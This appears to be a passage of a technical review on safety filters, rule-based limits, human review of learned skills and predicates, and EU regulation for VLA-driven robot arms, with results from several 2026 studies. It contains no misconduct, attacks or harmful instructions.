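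To find the smallest change, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h · u + αh ≥ 0

The policy proposes the velocity u₀, the filter outputs the velocity u, and ∇h is the direction in which the margin grows fastest. If the policy proposes 0.6 m/s towards the hand and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the hand to 0.4 m/s. It keeps the sideways speed at 0.3 m/s because moving sideways doesn't change the distance at that instant. If a proposal already meets the condition, the filter doesn't change it.

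A hand moving toward the gripper uses up part of the margin. If the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s from 0.30 m away, the gripper has to retreat at 0.1 m/s. If the hand approaches at 3 m/s from the same distance, the gripper would have to retreat at 2.6 m/s, which may be faster than the arm can move.

If the robot starts with a positive margin and every movement meets the condition, the margin never becomes negative. This guarantee is mathematical and holds for any policy, however badly trained, whereas trials can only estimate a risk. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) lists the assumptions behind it: the hazard stays still, the robot has exact measurements of itself and the hazard, the arm follows its commands continuously, and a permitted movement always exists. These assumptions hold only approximately for Agarwal's own filter. When it finds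 no permitted movement, it carries out the policy's original one and logs the event. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes an emergency stop instead.

### Rules about kinds of things

Designers can also write limits as logical rules over predicates. "Never carry a knife towards a person" becomes a condition that must hold at every moment, for every object x and every person p:

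Knife(x) ∧ Holding(robot, x) ∧ Person(p) → ¬MovesTowards(x, p)

When all three predicates on the left are true, the filter forbids any movement that brings the knife closer to the person. In the example above, it would reduce the 0.6 m/s to zero and keep the sideways 0.3 m/s. When any of the three is false, the rule has no effect. The rule applies at any distance, so a robot standing between two people would break it by moving the knife towards either of them, even when both are across the room. Designers might therefore apply it only when a person is within a metre or so.

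Limits differ in how much the robot has to recognise. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a filter that rejects any movement that fails any of eight checks. Several, such as those on joint angles, speed and the arm hitting itself, need only measurements of the robot's own body. The check for collisions with other objects also needs a map of where things are, but not of what they are. The knife rule needs categories as well.

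In their system, a learned model ranks up to 16 proposed movements, and the filter removes those that fail any of its eight checks. If none remain, the robot stops. If stopping doesn't resolve the problem, it backs up, looks for new movements or asks a person to take over. The checks aren't learned, so retraining the model can't loosen them.

Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes with each version. The system collided in 7% of episodes when it picked at random among movements that had passed the filter, and in 9% when it used the learned ranking without the filter. Random choice with the filter was therefore slightly safer than learned choice without it, though the random version completed only 31% of its tasks. Movements that passed all eight checks could still lead to a collision. The designers exclude blind spots in the sensors, unexpected loads and soft obstacles from any guarantee.

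### When perception misses the hand

The filter calculates h from a detected hand. If the camera software doesn't detect the hand, the filter can't calculate h, and the arm approaches at the full 0.6 m/s. If the software labels a knife as a spatula, Knife(x) is false and the robot may carry it towards anyone. Closed-set errors, like the tabletop robot calling a mug a cylinder, can therefore occur in the safeguard too.

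A rule with more conditions has more ways to fail. If the software recognises 95% of knives and 95% of people, and its errors are independent, a rule against carrying knives towards people takes effect in only about 90% of the cases where it should. Designers can reverse the default by forbidding the robot to carry anything towards a person unless it recognises the object as harmless. This keeps unrecognised knives away from people, but it also stops the robot from bringing them harmless objects it doesn't recognise, such as a sandwich. The robot can still carry a knife towards someone if it mistakes the knife for something harmless.

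In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine this failure in a warehouse. A forklift uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, but the system doesn't recognise the worker as a person, so the brake doesn't engage.

Average results can hide such errors. In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model names the object to protect in each scene. In one set of 624 simulated episodes, the collision rate was 22.44% whether the filter used the model's names or names that people had corrected. In six of those episodes, however, the model gave the same plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. Repeating the test would not necessarily expose the problem, because the error was systematic and affected few episodes.

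### Three filters for VLAs

Three filters from 2026 differ mainly in what they treat as an obstacle. Their developers tested all three with the VLA π0.5, without retraining the model, on versions of SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path.

Agarwal's filter guards against one hazard, which the vision-language model names. A detector then finds the hazard in the camera images, and the software uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and the filter keeps all five away from the hazard. Naming and detecting the hazard takes about 1.6 seconds, which is too long to repeat at every step, so the system does it once and then follows the hazard by tracking small patches of the image.

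Park and colleagues reverse the default, so their safety filter guards every detected object except the one the robot is reaching for. They identify that object using one of the VLA's attention heads, a component that weights some parts of the input more than others. This head concentrates on whatever the robot is about to approach. If its attention doesn't clearly favour one object, the filter treats them all as obstacles. But the filter still depends on a separate network trained to pick out movable objects, and can't guard anything that network misses.

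Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, do without names for obstacles. Their real robot uses two laser scanners and two stereo cameras to divide the space around it into 1 cm cells, each either occupied or free. The filter then calculates a single h for the whole space by solving Poisson's equation,

∇²h = f, with h = 0 on every surface

where f is negative throughout the free space. In one dimension, with two walls 1 m apart and f = −2, the solution is h = x(1 − x), where x is the distance from one wall. So h is 0.25 in the middle, 0.09 at 10 cm from a wall and 0 at the wall itself. The filter applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm and on any object the robot is holding.

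Solving the equation at 1 cm resolution throughout the workspace took about 260 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 26 cm. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use 3 cm cells for most of the space and 1 cm cells only around the task, which cuts the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

The table gives results without and with each filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks with moving obstacles.

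| | Agarwal | Park and colleagues | Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter guards against | One named hazard | Every detected object except the target | All occupied space except the targets |
| What it protects | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Gripper | Whole arm and held object |
| Episodes with a collision | 66% → 27% | 76% → 27% | 77% → 9% |
| Tasks completed | 63% → 61% | 69% → 69% | 49% → 56% |
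| Tasks completed without a collision | 29% → 50% | 21% → 56% | 18% → 52% |
| Computing time | 2 ms | 49 ms | 8.5 ms |

The studies used different obstacles and definitions of a collision, so the columns can't be read as a ranking. Agarwal, for example, counted a collision in any episode where the hazard moved more than 1 mm. The times also cover different work, and only the 49-millisecond figure includes finding the objects in the image. That is almost all of the 50 milliseconds between the robot's commands.

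Each column compares the same policy with and without a limit on action, the kind of experiment missing from Alberts's thesis. The limit prevented most of the collisions while the VLA kept its whole vocabulary, so designers can control behaviour, at least for collisions, without a closed list of words.

Better perception would prevent some of the remaining collisions. In Agarwal's test with a hazard that moved 30 cm away, the robot collided in 30% of episodes when the filter kept using the hazard's original position and in 22% when it tracked the hazard. When the filter had the hazard's exact shape and movement from the simulator, the robot still collided in 18%, so perception errors can't explain those collisions. Some may have involved the elbow or upper arm, which the filter doesn't guard, or happened because the arm moved differently than predicted.

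Tracking made a larger difference in Park and colleagues' experiments. When obstacles moved, the robot collided in 71% of episodes with a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start, compared with 27% with their filter, which tracked the obstacle. When obstacles stayed still, the fixed-position filter had the lower collision rate, 21% against 27%, but it had received the exact position from the simulator.

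Even the filter based on occupied space needs to recognise some objects. The robot has to touch the object it picks up, so Wilkinson and colleagues use a detector to draw boxes around that object and its destination, and remove those boxes from the map. If somebody's fingers are inside the box around a banana, the filter may stop protecting them. The filter of Park and colleagues exempts whatever the robot is heading for. If the user asks for a blue cylinder and the VLA reaches for the teal mug, the filter will allow it to grip the mug.

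Neither the map nor the ellipsoid distinguishes a cushion from a full glass. *VLPSA* also can't protect anything its sensors never detect, such as a mug hidden behind a box.

There are fewer results from real robots. When a bottle or box was in the way, Agarwal's small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without. Wilkinson and colleagues had a person and a ball repeatedly enter the workspace while a robot put a banana in a bowl. The robot completed the task twice, and the measured margin stayed positive throughout the trial.

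Other researchers train the filter itself. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that receive the limit as a sentence. The filters reduced collisions, but those that worked from camera images completed fewer tasks than those given the true positions of objects. The camera-based filters also still had high collision rates on two tasks, including wiping. A user can state a new limit without writing a formula for h, but the filter then has to learn what the sentence refers to, as the policy does.

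### When the filter pushes the robot off course

A safety filter can prevent a collision but still leave the robot unable to finish its task. The demonstrations used to train a VLA may all follow nearly the same path. If the filter pushes the arm off that path, the network receives camera images unlike any in its training data, and the actions it proposes next may be useless.

Huang and colleagues measured this loss on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, a VLA from the chipmaker Nvidia, on three sets of demonstrations of equal size. In the first, people always took the direct path. In the second, three-quarters of the demonstrations followed a curved path or one to the left or right, with no obstacle present. In the third, three-quarters went over or around an obstacle. The table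 shows how many of 20 attempts completed the task.

| Task and model | Direct paths, no filter | Direct paths, filter | Varied paths, filter | Paths around obstacles, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every attempt without the filter, even when it completed the task, and never hit it with the filter. If the 240 filtered attempts in the table were independent, the collision rate in this setting is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. These attempts provide little evidence about risks as small as 1 in 10,000, or about what happens when the detector misses a hand.

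Adding the filter to π0.5 reduced its success to 1 attempt in 20. More varied demonstrations solved most of the problem, even when they contained no obstacles. The benefit also carried over between tasks. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on direct demonstrations of closing the drawer and an equal number of demonstrations that took detours with the sponge. With the filter, it then closed the drawer in 65% of attempts.

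The varied demonstrations could not replace the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided familiar obstacles in 80% of attempts after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

Alternatively, the filter can slow the robot along its intended path but never push it off. The robot then stays in situations it has trained for, but it can't get past an object that blocks the way.

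Similar failures occurred in the simulated tests. With stationary obstacles, Agarwal's robot avoided the hazard but did not finish the task in 21.9% of episodes when a filter guarded its gripper, wrist and forearm, up from 1.5%. In one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced the success rate from 49.5% to 39%. Some of these failures occurred after the filter had pushed the robot off its path and the VLA then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. The VLA receives no signal when the filter intervenes, so it may keep proposing the same forbidden movement.

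### What European law will require

From 20 January 2027, European law will require manufacturers to limit what many learning machines can do. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Under Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, such a system must not cause a machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The regulation originally set a starting date of 14 January, but a correction moved it to 20 January, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions.

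The regulation excludes machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, and household appliances covered by certain other EU rules on electrical and radio equipment. A robot sold for home use could therefore be excluded, depending on how the law classifies the product.

A manufacturer can define a movement space in metres and enforce it from the robot's own joint angles, without recognising anything in the scene. Defining the task is harder, and the regulation's list of definitions includes neither "task" nor "movement space". The tabletop robot's task could be its 72 commands. A VLA accepts any sentence, so its manufacturer might define the task as tidying kitchens. A filter would then have to interpret the scene to decide whether throwing away a half-full bottle counts as tidying, and it could make the same mistakes as the policy.

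The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the rules again by amending both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational safety, the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, which contains the rule on task and movement space.

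Ståhl and Romani report that the Commission has until August 2028 to do so. Until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply, according to a summary published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

They also point out that their imaginary forklift driver has no record that would show why the brake failed. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only to show that the machine complies if a national authority asks. This provision would not entitle the driver to see the data.

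Section 1.2.1 also restricts what a machine may change by learning. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A robot could therefore learn the word "teal" or a better way to wipe a table, but it could not halve its 10 cm minimum distance from a person's hand if that might hurt someone.

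It is less clear how this applies when learning changes the perception that a limit depends on. Suppose retraining a robot's detector on new kitchen objects makes it stop recognising hands in oven gloves. The 10 cm rule is still in the program, but it no longer protects anyone wearing the gloves.

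## Adding new categories and skills under human control

Anything a robot learns can change what its existing limits cover. For example, a detector may stop recognising gloved hands after retraining. Designers can keep some control by having people name, read or test what the robot adds before the robot acts on it.

### Asking a person for a name

A robot that declines to name a teal mug can ask somebody what it is. Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2017), in *Opportunistic Active Learning for Grounding Natural Language Descriptions*, tested question-asking on a real robot that had to work out which of several objects a person had described. The robot could also ask questions unrelated to the request. For example, while looking for a red can, it might ask whether "soft" applies to a nearby sponge. These questions led it to pick the right object more often over time. A project summary,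 *Natural Language Understanding for Robots with Dialog Learning and Language Grounding*, adds that people rated the robot that asked such questions as more fun to interact with.

The questions take up the user's time now and may help only with a later request, possibly from someone else. The robot can also ask only about objects in front of it, which are often not the most informative ones. In the earlier example, a word depends on two of ten yes/no features, and a robot could typically learn it from about 36 random examples. If the robot has one object to which the word applies and can choose the others freely, it needs only ten questions. It asks about ten objects that each differ from the first in a single feature, and every "no" reveals a feature the word requires. But a table rarely holds ten objects that each differ from a mug in just one feature. Asking whether each word applies to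 each object would take too long, since 20 objects and 50 words make 1,000 questions, or almost an hour and a half at five seconds each.

A robot can learn which questions to ask. The project summary describes an agent that did this through reinforcement learning on a collection of labelled photographs. It identified objects more accurately and in shorter conversations than an agent with a fixed policy. Designers can also make the questions more enjoyable. In *Grounding the Meaning of Words through Vision and Interactive Gameplay*, Parde, Hair and colleagues had robots learn about objects and the words for them through repeated games of I Spy, so that people without technical training could extend a robot's knowledge.

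A name helps only if the robot examines the object in the right way, as Ripley did when it lifted things to find the heavy one. In other work from the project that produced the question-choosing agent, people suggested the best action for investigating some properties, and the robot used similarities between words to choose actions for other properties. For example, if people recommend lifting for "heavy", the robot can infer that lifting will also help with "light".

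People also make mistakes when they correct robots. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) points out that robots that accept spoken corrections typically treat them as reliable instruction. Its system, for simulated agents that act through text, treats a correction as a hypothesis until observations confirm or contradict it. If a user insists that the mug is in the cupboard, the agent can look there. Names are harder to check, because a person who calls a teal mug "green" may draw the boundary between green and blue in a different place. The robot can only find out what other people call it.

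### Inventing predicates for planning

To plan, a robot needs not only names for objects but also predicates for the conditions under which its actions work, such as whether a table is clear enough to wipe. Researchers now have robots invent these predicates from experience, much as the curious robot formed categories that a person named later.

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Pixels to Predicates* with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Spot already had skills such as grasping, dumping out a bin and wiping. It also had four predicates, for whether it was holding an object, whether its hand was empty, whether one object was inside another and whether somebody had wiped a table. People recorded six first-person demonstrations of clearing and wiping.

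A vision-language model looked at the images before and after each skill and proposed predicates that might matter, such as NoObjectsOnTop(table). It then judged whether each one was true in each image. Finally, a search program added predicates to the chosen set Ψ one at a time, always picking the candidate ψ that gave the lowest value of

J(Ψ ∪ {ψ})

J is a planning score that is lower when the predicates help the planner find plans like the demonstrated ones with less searching. Suppose J starts at 900, NoObjectsOnTop lowers it to 240, and IsEraser then lowers it to 90. If IsGreen would only lower it to 88 and the designers require an improvement of at least 5, the search for predicates stops without adding IsGreen.

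The system also learned what each skill requires and what it changes. Wiping, for example, requires an eraser in the hand and a clear table. Spot could therefore plan to dump out a bin to get the eraser inside, wipe the table and put the eraser back, although no demonstration showed that sequence.

Athalye and colleagues tested plans for new objects, rooms and goals. The system planned correctly in all 15 cleaning trials and in 10 of 15 trials with a juice machine. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations succeeded in 11 and 5 of these trials, respectively. The model usually proposed more than 100 predicates, and in simulation the system failed completely when it kept them all. When the model chose which predicates to keep, it kept redundant ones, such as both "raw" and "cooked" for a burger patty, and did worse than the search. All the failures on the real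 tasks came from wrong judgements about whether a predicate was true. The model used in those tasks was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, so a current one would probably make fewer such errors.

A person can read a short list of named predicates, unlike the weights of a VLA. But J scores predicates only by how much they help planning. If no demonstration depended on whether an object was fragile, the search would discard IsFragile, and a person who read only the final list might not notice it was missing. Reviewers should therefore read the rejected candidates too.

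The wording of a predicate can also mislead people, because two predicates that look interchangeable can have opposite effects when the robot lacks information. Spot's system treats "unknown" as "false". *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that planners usually do this with any fact missing from their description of the scene, and that people have to interpret the symbols together with the procedure that supplies the facts. If the camera can't see the tabletop, NoObjectsOnTop is false, so the robot doesn't wipe. If the search had instead kept a predicate called ObjectOnTop, that would be false too, and the robot might sweep a mug onto the floor.

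### Where people can intervene

For *ConceptTree* (2026), people reviewed the concepts that a language model had proposed for a robot. They removed those that were ambiguous, duplicated, irrelevant to the task or invisible to the camera, then fixed the list before training. This gives people a veto, but the robot is again limited to a fixed list. People did not review every label. A vision-language model labelled only the first of every 50 images after a skill began, and the software copied its answers to the other 49. If a hand enters the picture at the tenth image, the label can be wrong for the rest of the 50.

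People can also correct predicates while the robot is working. In *InterPreT* (2024), a person might explain that the robot can't pick up a coaster because it is too large to grasp. A language model turns this into a new predicate for graspable objects and writes a short program to check whether the predicate holds. Later explanations provide more examples for correcting the program. An explanation of why an action failed is more informative than a yes or no.

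Other systems leave the person out of this step. *PDDL-ART* (2026) evaluates each predicate on images from a demonstration and on images of the robot performing a similar action, then uses a language model to repair any predicate whose results don't match. It also sets the thresholds for distance-based predicates automatically. That is convenient for stacking blocks, but a person should check the threshold if a safety rule uses the predicate "near a hand".

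*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having robots learn skills and predicates together from their failures. In one simulated task, a robot fails to pick up a hammer because the drawer is closed. It practises by reinforcement learning until it reaches a situation from which its old plan works, and so learns a skill for pulling the drawer open. It then needs a predicate that describes when the skill is useful. "The drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" fit its experience equally well, which is an instance of Quine's problem. To tell them apart, the robot creates simulated scenes in which the drawer is open but the hammer is elsewhere.

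On average across four simulated settings, the system solved 70% of tasks that combined familiar elements in new ways. After the first stage of the drawer task, it solved 96% of new tasks, compared with 1% for a method that learned to recover from failures but learned no predicates. People still designed the sequence of training tasks to provoke useful failures. The system also depends on the robot's ability to detect a failure and identify the object responsible.

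Learning a new skill can make earlier predicates unreliable. When the robot learns to push a block away from the hammer, it may also nudge the drawer into positions the robot has never seen, and its classifier for "open" starts making errors. Li and colleagues call this "semantic drift" and retrain the old classifiers whenever the robot learns a new skill. In a block-stacking task, success on new tasks was 84% with this retraining and 47% without it.

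Drift also affects any rule written with such a predicate, such as one that forbids the robot to reach into a drawer unless it is open. If the designers freeze the classifier for "open", the rule relies on answers that become less accurate, but if they let the robot retrain it, what the rule covers can change, as with the gloved hands. Either way, they have to test the rule again after each new skill.

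### Skills that robots find or write

Robots can also find skills in recordings that nobody has divided into steps. In *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave their system recordings labelled only with the overall task. The system compares each moment with a set of learned patterns and converts the distances into probabilities. A movement particular to one task lies close to one pattern, so the probabilities have low entropy (0.28 bits for 96%, 2% and 2%). A movement common to several tasks lies about equally far from several patterns, so the entropy is higher (1.58 bits for three equal probabilities). A sharp change in entropy therefore suggests that one kind of skill has ended and another has begun.

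After dividing the recordings more finely, the system groups similar segments into skills. In a simulated kitchen, it combined these skills to carry out a task it had not seen. Zhu and colleagues report that the skills match human intuition, but the system identifies each one only by a number, so a person has to watch a skill to find out what it does. The system also makes all recordings of a task follow a single standard sequence of skills, so if one demonstrator moved a glass out of the way first, that step might disappear.

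Skills written as programs are easier to inspect. A language model writes the code, the robot runs it, and the model revises it after a failure. Some systems store successful programs for later tasks, and some compare several candidate programs. Jena and colleagues examined 30 systems that write code and found three that do all of this: ASPIRE, ENPIRE and RoboClaw, all from 2026. ENPIRE practises on physical robots and resets the scene automatically between attempts.

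In these systems the robot does much of its own testing, and a program can pass by luck. A program that works 80% of the time has about a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of succeeding in all of 20 trials. If the system tries 50 such programs and keeps any with a perfect record, there is a 44% chance that it keeps at least one. Designers should therefore retest any program the system keeps on a fresh set of trials. Even a single program that succeeds in all 20 new trials could fail up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

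Reading the code helps, because a person can see which commands a skill uses before the robot runs it. But no general procedure can verify every program, and Jena and colleagues note that a skill's effect also depends on the scene, as with SayCan's scripted way of putting things down. They suggest that skills should declare the conditions they need, pass tests in simulation and run under a monitor. No accepted standard exists for recording who wrote a skill and how they tested it, which matters more as owners start to download skills from strangers.

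In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the system asks a person for a correction after a failure or at the end of an attempt, and turns the answer into a short rule or piece of code. It consults all stored corrections when it writes new programs, so the user doesn't have to keep repeating instructions such as "hold the mug by its handle". Bad corrections also persist, so people need a way to read and delete what the robot has stored.

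### Limits on concepts inside a VLA

A VLA has no list of predicates to review, but designers can look for concepts in its internal numbers. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to weaken dangerous concepts without retraining the model. The method tries to detect that the robot is about to do something like putting petrol on a stove, whereas a safety filter uses distances and positions.

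A vision-language model lists concepts that occur in the VLA's tasks, such as bowls, knives and petrol. For each concept, a language model writes about 40 instructions that mention it and assigns a harm score w between 0 and 1. When given each instruction, the VLA computes a list of numbers h just before choosing an action. The direction in which these lists vary most becomes the direction for the concept, and 128 of these directions form a dictionary D.

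When the robot receives a real instruction, the method expresses h as a combination of a few concepts by finding the coefficients z that minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + α Σᵢ |zᵢ| + β Σᵢ zᵢ²

The term with α pushes most coefficients to zero, and the term with β keeps the rest stable. The method then adds up the danger:

s = Σᵢ wᵢ |zᵢ|

If s exceeds 0.85, the method cuts the coefficients of the eight most dangerous concepts by 60% and passes the altered numbers on. Suppose, using invented values, that petrol has a coefficient of 0.8 and a harm score of 0.9, while a stove has a coefficient of 0.6 and a harm score of 0.4. Then s is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.96, so the method intervenes. If the robot is carrying petrol to the garage, with no stove involved, s is 0.72 and the robot proceeds.

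Wen and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks whose instructions they had made dangerous, such as an instruction to put a metal mug in the microwave. They also tried telling the model in writing to avoid harm.

| | No defence | Written warning | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA: dangerous instructions carried out | 84.7% | 41.2% | 7.8% |
| OpenVLA: ordinary tasks completed | 78.6% | 67.4% | 75.8% |
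| π0.5: dangerous instructions carried out | 86.3% | 44.5% | 9.1% |
| π0.5: ordinary tasks completed | 79.4% | 69.2% | 76.9% |

These effects are large, and the drawback is small. Results from a second test, on household tasks where dangers arise along the way, are harder to interpret. Success fell from 66.5% to 59.2%, while "safe success" rose from 27.3% to 72.5%. By the published definitions, every safe success is also a success, so the final safe success rate can't be higher than 59.2%.

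The method depends on each direction matching the human word. Wen and colleagues checked this by looking at the examples that most strongly activated each of seven concepts. On average, 88% of them involved the concept, compared with 26% for random directions. Weakening a single concept, such as "knife", reduced unsafe behaviour in related tasks by an average of 57 percentage points and lowered performance on similar harmless tasks by 1.4 points. So the directions roughly match their labels. The weakest match was "child", at 84%, which is a problem for a rule about handing knives to children.

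The low rate of dangerous actions is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. When the researchers shuffled the harm scores among the dangerous concepts, the rate for OpenVLA rose only from 7.8% to 13.1%, so most of the protection doesn't require the right score for each concept. The total also doesn't reflect how concepts are related. "Give the knife to the child" and "take the knife away from the child" may activate the same two concepts, so the method could hinder taking the knife away as much as handing it over.

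The dictionary is a fixed list of dangers, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss hazards nobody anticipated. With a third model, the rate of dangerous actions was 73.4% without a dictionary, 10.9% with one built for the same test and 27.6% with one built for the other test. The researchers also derived the directions from sentences, and in the main test the instruction stated the danger. If a user says "put the can on the stove" and only a small label shows that it contains petrol, the VLA may never activate the concept.

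### When a rule outlives its categories

All these methods face a problem that Peter de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Designers often state an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may refer to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

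He proposed translating between the two models according to what they predict. The agent looks for probabilities P(s | s′) that link each new state s′ to old states s, so that both models agree as closely as possible about the results of the same actions. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states linked to it:

U_new(s′) = Σₛ P(s | s′) U_old(s)

A simplified version for the tabletop robot uses kinds of object instead of states. Its designers set a penalty of 10 for dropping a cylinder and none for dropping a cube. In the old model, cubes never break when dropped, but 60% of cylinders do, because most are mugs. The robot then learns to tell mugs, vases, rolling pins and beakers apart. It translates each new category into the mixture of "cylinder" and "cube" whose chance of breaking is closest to that category's.

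| Object | Old category | Breaks when dropped | Share of "cylinder" | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Cylinder | 80% | 1 | 10 |
| Square vase | Cube | 80% | 1 | 10 |
| Rolling pin | Cylinder | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Plastic beaker | Cylinder | 15% | 0.25 | 2.5 |

If the designers wanted to prevent breakages, the translation improves on their rule, because it protects the vase, which the old categories left out, and stops protecting the rolling pin. But they may have written the rule because cylinders roll under people's feet, in which case the robot should especially not be free to drop the rolling pin. The translated rule depends on which predictions the robot compares, and that choice is another prior.

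Averaging also reduces the penalty for dropping the beaker to 2.5, so a robot that gains 3 points by dropping it will do so. The designers may have meant the penalty as a prohibition, but after the translation a large enough gain can outweigh it.

De Blanc offered his method as a first step and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Meanwhile, designers can keep the old classifier running alongside the new one and apply the rule to whatever the old one classifies as a cylinder. The rule then keeps its old scope, including the gap for vases, but semantic drift can still make the old classifier less accurate. Where possible, designers can also use limits that don't depend on categories, such as a cap on the arm's force.

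For rules that need categories, the safest approach is probably for the robot to ask a person. It can list the objects on which the old category and the translation disagree (here the vase, the rolling pin and the beaker), ask one question about each, and treat all three as forbidden until the person decides. This works only if the robot knows which categories have changed. That is feasible with named predicates, but retraining a VLA shifts many internal concepts at once and doesn't produce a list of what changed.

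### The dispute over open-ended learning

Robots that invent new skills and goals indefinitely would face this problem repeatedly. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can keep such open-ended learning within limits.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, 2020) describes the difficulty of controlling an open-ended search. People run such a search to get results they couldn't have specified, so they can't list in advance everything it should avoid. Tighter constraints make the search more predictable but may also prevent the discoveries people hoped for. The paper treats the balance between control and creativity as a research question and doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless.

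Gianluca Baldassarre and colleagues are more optimistic about directing the learning. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), they propose that people give the robot a purpose, which it represents internally as desires and turns into specific goals in each setting. A purpose of keeping the kitchen tidy might become a desire for clear worktops and then the goal of putting a mug in the cupboard. The robot still chooses what to practise, but it spends less time on useless skills. They recognise that the desires may not match the purpose and that the robot may turn them into the wrong goals, such as throwing the mug away to clear the worktop. The robot therefore still needs limits on what it may do, even though the purpose narrows what it explores.

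In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who watches a system and predicts what it will produce later. The system is novel if, for a fixed amount of watching, later products eventually become harder to predict. It is learnable if the observer's expected error for a given product falls with more watching. A household robot would meet both conditions if its owner couldn't have predicted its hundredth skill after seeing ten, but found it less surprising after seeing ninety. Under this definition, a system that people can no longer learn to predict isn't open-ended for them, which gives designers a reason to keep its products understandable. Meeting the definition doesn't make a system safe, because a skill can be both understandable and dangerous.

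Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues replied in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that these systems are especially hard to align, predict and control because they keep changing and build on their own output. Approving such a system at one time gives little assurance about it a month later. Li and colleagues' robot learner, ReSYNC, gives this argument some support, since a single new skill disturbed predicates that had worked before.

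Neither side has tested its position on a household robot over months of learning. The more cautious view has the better argument about rules that depend on learned categories, but not about fixed physical limits. A designer could also let the robot invent skills freely in simulation but use each one in a real kitchen only after a person has approved it. The robot could then add skills only as fast as people had time to test them. If it already had 100 approved skills, testing a new one both before and after each of them would take 200 trials, or almost seven hours at two minutes per trial.
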